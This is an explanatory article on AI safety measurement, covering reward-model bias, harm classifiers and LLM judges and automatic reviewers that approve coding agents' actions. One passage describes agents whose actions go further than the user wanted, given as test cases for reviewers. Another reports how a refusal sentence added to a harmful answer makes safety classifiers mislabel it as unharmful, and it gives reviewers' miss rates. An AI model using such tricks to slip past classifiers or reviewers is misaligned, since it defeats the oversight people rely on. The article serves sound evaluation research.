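Suppose that, for every dangerous request in a dataset, the preferred answer apologises and contains no instructions, while the rejected answer gives instructions without apologising. One reward model could give two points for the apology, and another two points for leaving out the instructions. Both would fit the data equally well, and more comparisons of the same kind would not show which is right.

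*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) makes a general version of this argument. Many reward functions can explain the same preferences, so a misleading feature can be indistinguishable from one that people care about. Telling them apart requires something beyond the preferences, such as changing one feature at a time or making an additional assumption.

They also found that correcting one bias can make another worse. They trained a small language model with a reward that penalised long answers. As they increased the penalty, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens (words or pieces of words), but the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty caused neither change. The penalty could have reduced accuracy directly, by leaving the model fewer tokens to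 work out an answer, so the experiment does not show that overconfidence caused the errors.

Tests of the reward model alone can miss such failures. Lamparth and colleagues re-examined a published correction for length, which had cut the average correlation between length and reward from 0.32 to 0.04 across a set of answers. When they compared answers to the same prompt, four of the five corrected reward models favoured shorter ones, and three of those four had a stronger length bias than before the correction. They also prove that a correction that will improve the final language model and one that will make it worse can give identical results on fixed test data. They recommend using the corrected reward to train a model or select answers, then checking the resulting answers for changes in length, confidence and flattery. None of the 30 published studies they surveyed reported enough of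 this evidence.

### Labelling the request, the answer and the refusal

The problem is more direct for harm classifiers. Suppose a chatbot receives 1,000 requests for instructions that could hurt someone, refuses 950 and fulfills the other 50. If a company labels each conversation by whether it ended with harmful content, the 950 refused requests enter the training data as harmless. A classifier that uses only the request will then learn that such requests carry a 5% risk. That matches the observed risk for this chatbot, but it would be dangerously low if the company used it to screen requests for a model that refuses less often.

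Labelling the parts separately avoids this. *WildGuard* (2024) introduced a classifier with three tasks, which are to detect harmful requests, harmful answers and refusals. The labels can occur in several combinations:

| Conversation | Harmful request? | Harmful answer? | Refusal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous request, refused | Yes | No | Yes |
| Dangerous request, answered with instructions | Yes | Yes | No |
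| Dangerous request, answered only with safety advice | Yes | No | No |
| Harmless request, refused | No | No | Yes |
| Refusal and instructions in the same answer | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All 1,000 requests in the example would now count as dangerous, whatever the chatbot did. The label depends on someone's judgement of the request instead of on how the conversation ended.

### Testing whether refusals work as a shortcut

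Labelling refusal and harmfulness separately does not help a classifier learn about harmful refusals if its training data contains none. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, examined the 21,286 answers to harmful requests in WildGuard's training data. All 10,651 refusals were labelled "unharmful", while 78% of the other answers were labelled harmful. In a second dataset, only 114 of 19,750 refusals were labelled harmful.

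Developers often get harmless answers from safety-trained models, which tend to refuse, and harmful answers from models without that training. The data therefore contain almost no answers that include both a refusal and harmful content, so a harm classifier can do well on these data by treating any refusal as a sign of safety, even if all the labels are correct.

To test for this shortcut, Feng and colleagues took answers already labelled harmful, added a sentence of refusal, and left the rest unchanged. For comparison, they added sentences that were not refusals. They tried three sentences of each kind on nine classifiers and counted the harmful answers whose label changed to "unharmful" at least once. These are the results on WildGuard's test set, which has 282 harmful answers:

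| Classifiers | Changed by a refusal sentence | Changed by another sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Three trained on the two datasets above | 16–38% | 1–6% |
| Four with undisclosed training data | 6–18% | 4–5% |
| Two trained on a dataset with more varied safe answers | 5–6% | 4–5% |

WildGuard itself changed the most. It originally detected 67% of the harmful answers, but only about 30% kept the correct label with all three refusal sentences. Training it to recognise refusals as a separate task had not prevented the shortcut. In nearly 40% of cases where a refusal sentence changed its harm label, it did not classify the answer as a refusal.

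This is strong evidence that refusal wording can change a classifier's verdict, because the harmful content stayed the same. The evidence that gaps in the training data caused the problem is weaker, because the nine classifiers also differ in size and underlying model, and the study did not train the same classifier with and without the missing combination.

Feng and colleagues reduced the effect in seven of the classifiers by disabling a small set of internal components. The average share of changed labels fell from 16.4% to 3.4%, about the same share that other sentences had changed before the repair. The classifiers detected harmful answers about as well as before. The five that also label refusals recognised slightly fewer genuine refusals, 96.9% compared with 98.9% before.

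General-purpose language models can make a similar mistake when developers use them to judge safety. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) gave 11 models pairs of answers that were identical except that one began with an apology. The correct verdict was a tie, but GPT-4 Turbo almost always judged the apologetic answer safer. One model preferred the answer without the apology, and another was almost unaffected. When the two answers came from different models, as in ordinary use, adding apologies to one model's answers changed its share of wins by at most 15 percentage points. These judges date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures may not apply to current models.

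A model can match human judgments and still rely on the shortcut. If most safe answers in a test set contain an apology, a model that detects only apologies will match human judgments most of the time. The pneumonia models passed their accuracy tests for much the same reason. Keywords can also be misleading clues. *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, by Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues, reports that safety classifiers often rely on them and do much worse when the mix of keywords changes.

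All these experiments test how models judge text they are given. No published study appears to have shown that a deployed language-model classifier learned to rate dangerous requests as safe because another model had refused them. Showing this would require examining a company's own training logs, or comparing classifiers trained on one label for the whole conversation with those trained on separate labels for each part.

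### How automatic reviewers judge an agent's actions

Coding agents create a third kind of record when people or other models approve the agents' actions before they happen. Three companies have described how their automatic reviewers work.

In Claude Code's auto mode, the agent can read files and edit the project it is working on without review. A language model reviews most other actions, such as running commands. According to Anthropic, this model receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, and applies written rules about matters such as irreversible deletion. A quick first check leans towards blocking, and a slower second check reconsiders anything the first flagged.

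OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, runs most actions in a *sandbox*, an environment with restricted access. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a second agent that reviews requests to act outside the sandbox, considering the user's intent, the security policy and the likely effects. In an illustrative set of 10,000 actions inside the company, 720 needed review. The reviewer approved 713 and denied seven. After four denials, Codex continued in a safer way, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

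The coding tool Cursor uses a small language model that can open relevant files before deciding whether to approve an action. Gomes and McPeak note in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that a command to run a script may be safe or unsafe depending on the script's contents. The model's main rule is to be more lenient when less is at stake.

None of these accounts describes training a reviewer on whether past sessions ended in damage. The reviewers are language models that judge each proposed action against instructions, which avoids the most direct form of the outcome problem. The companies still needed labelled examples to test them:

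| | Real actions used in tests | Dangerous actions used in tests | Share blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 10,000 by employees' agents | 52 real, 1,000 artificial | 0.4% of harmless actions |
| OpenAI | A sample from internal use in March 2026 | Artificial | About 1% of reviewed actions |
| Cursor | 6,122 labelled examples from about 12 hours of internal use | Artificial | About 4% of reviewed actions |

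The last column cannot be used to rank the reviewers by strictness, because the companies send different actions for review and Anthropic's figure covers only false alarms. Cursor also removed duplicates of common actions from its test examples, so their mix differs from that in daily use. When Cursor changed its policy on what to block, it also had to update the labels.

OpenAI and Cursor both explain that artificial cases were necessary because ordinary use contains too few dangerous ones. But artificial cases may be easier to judge. Anthropic's reviewer missed 5.7% of the artificial dangerous actions and 17% of the real ones. This comparison is uncertain because the two sets covered different kinds of danger and there were only 52 real cases, so the 95% confidence interval for the 17% runs from about 9% to 30%. OpenAI's reviewer missed about 10% of artificial cases in which an agent went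 further than the user wanted, and there is no published figure for real ones.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, its reviewer had identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. A deletion that one user asked for can be a disaster for another, so an action's technical effects are not enough to label it, even if they are predicted perfectly.

### What users' approvals leave out

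Anthropic's account of building auto mode gives a 93% user approval rate for Claude Code's requests, while the company's later announcement gives 97%. The two figures may cover different periods or users.

An approval is weak evidence that anyone checked the action. Anthropic warns that people stop paying close attention after many approval requests. It does not appear to have published the share of agent actions that a person supervises, and its figures for work done without manual approval count sessions, not actions. An approval rate can also describe only a small part of what an agent does. In OpenAI's example, the older system would have required a person's approval for only 7.2% of actions.

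Suppose an agent asks for approval 10,000 times, and 100 of the proposed actions would cause damage if they ran. Users refuse 700 requests, including 90 of the damaging ones. The other ten damaging actions run, so 0.1% of the logged requests lead to damage. Without the approval step, the rate would have been 1%.

The company is considering an automatic reviewer that would miss 17 of the 100 dangerous requests. That is more than the ten incidents in the log, but the company can't conclude from the incident count alone that the reviewer is worse than the users. Ten incidents could also have come from 20 dangerous requests, of which tired users stopped only half. The same reviewer would miss three or four of those 20, which would be a clear improvement.

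The company could also use the log to train a new classifier. The choice of label would determine what it learned:

| An action counts as dangerous if | Damaging actions labelled correctly | Harmless actions labelled dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| It caused damage | 10 of 100 | 0 of 9,900 |
| The user refused it | 90 of 100 | 610 of 9,900 |
| Either happened | 100 of 100 | 610 of 9,900 |

The third label identifies every damaging action only because the example assumes that each one had a visible effect. In practice, a leaked password might go unnoticed for months.

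A better option is to have experts label each proposed action by what it would do if it ran, so that the label doesn't depend on whether the user approves the action. But the classifier will learn the experts' mistakes, much as a robot trained on takeovers learns its operator's habits. If the experts all wrongly assume a script is harmless, the classifier will probably learn to label it harmless, and a test that uses the same experts' labels won't reveal the mistake.

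When labels come from users' choices, a reviewer's correct decision can be scored as an error. OpenAI found that its reviewer accepted 99.1% of the requests that users had approved. If some of the remaining 0.9% were dangerous actions that users had approved carelessly, the reviewer was right to block them, but doing so lowered its score.

A second review of approved actions would help reveal such mistakes. Unlike the random release of blocked payments, it would not let any additional dangerous action through. But the mistakes are rare. In the example, ten of the 9,300 approved actions were damaging, so a random sample of 500 would include any of them at most about half the time. The company could instead sample more heavily from the actions that look riskiest and weight the results to correct for this, provided every approved action has some chance of selection.

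### Harm compared with what would otherwise have happened

Experts who label an action also need a definition of harm. Richens, Beard and Thompson, in *Counterfactual harm* (2022), define it by comparing what happened with what would have happened if the agent had taken a default action, such as doing nothing:

expected harm = E[max(0, U_default − U_action)].

Here U measures how well off the person is. The formula for expected harm counts only the cases in which the action leaves the person worse off, and expected benefit counts only those in which it leaves them better off. The action's average effect is the expected benefit minus the expected harm.

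They illustrate the definition with a disease that kills half of untreated patients and has two treatments. The first cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. The second cures 80% and kills the other 20%.

| | First treatment | Second treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who survive | 80% | 80% |
| Saved by the treatment | 30% | 40% |
| Killed by the treatment | 0% | 10% |

Even a perfect randomised trial would not distinguish the two. It would show that 50% of patients survive without treatment and 80% with it, but the treatment could be killing anywhere from none of the patients to 20% of them. A trial can therefore measure the average risk without intervention and still not show how many people the intervention harmed. Calculating that number requires a model of how the treatment works in each patient.

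The distinction can affect decisions such as what dose of a drug to give. Richens and colleagues applied their definition to a model of the drug aripiprazole, based on trial data. In the model, a dose slightly below the one with the greatest average improvement reduced expected harm by 90% and the average improvement by only 2%. This result depends on the model's assumptions about how patients differ, which the trials could not fully test.

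They also prove a limit that applies to reward models. Suppose an AI system chooses actions using a score that depends only on the situation, the action and the outcome. Under mild conditions, there is always some change in how actions lead to outcomes that would make the system choose a needlessly harmful action, even if it could retrain afterwards. Learning the score from human feedback does not avoid this. The proof does not show how likely such a change is.

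How much harm an action causes also depends on the default it is compared with. Suppose an agent deletes a backup that the system was due to delete that night. Compared with doing nothing, the deletion causes almost no harm. But if the agent would normally have asked first, and the user would have chosen to keep the backup, then the user has lost it because of the deletion.

A command awaiting approval does not run by default, but refusing it can still be harmful compared with letting it run. If a user rejects an urgent security update and an intruder then gets in, the approval log may wrongly record the update as a dangerous command that the user was right to stop.
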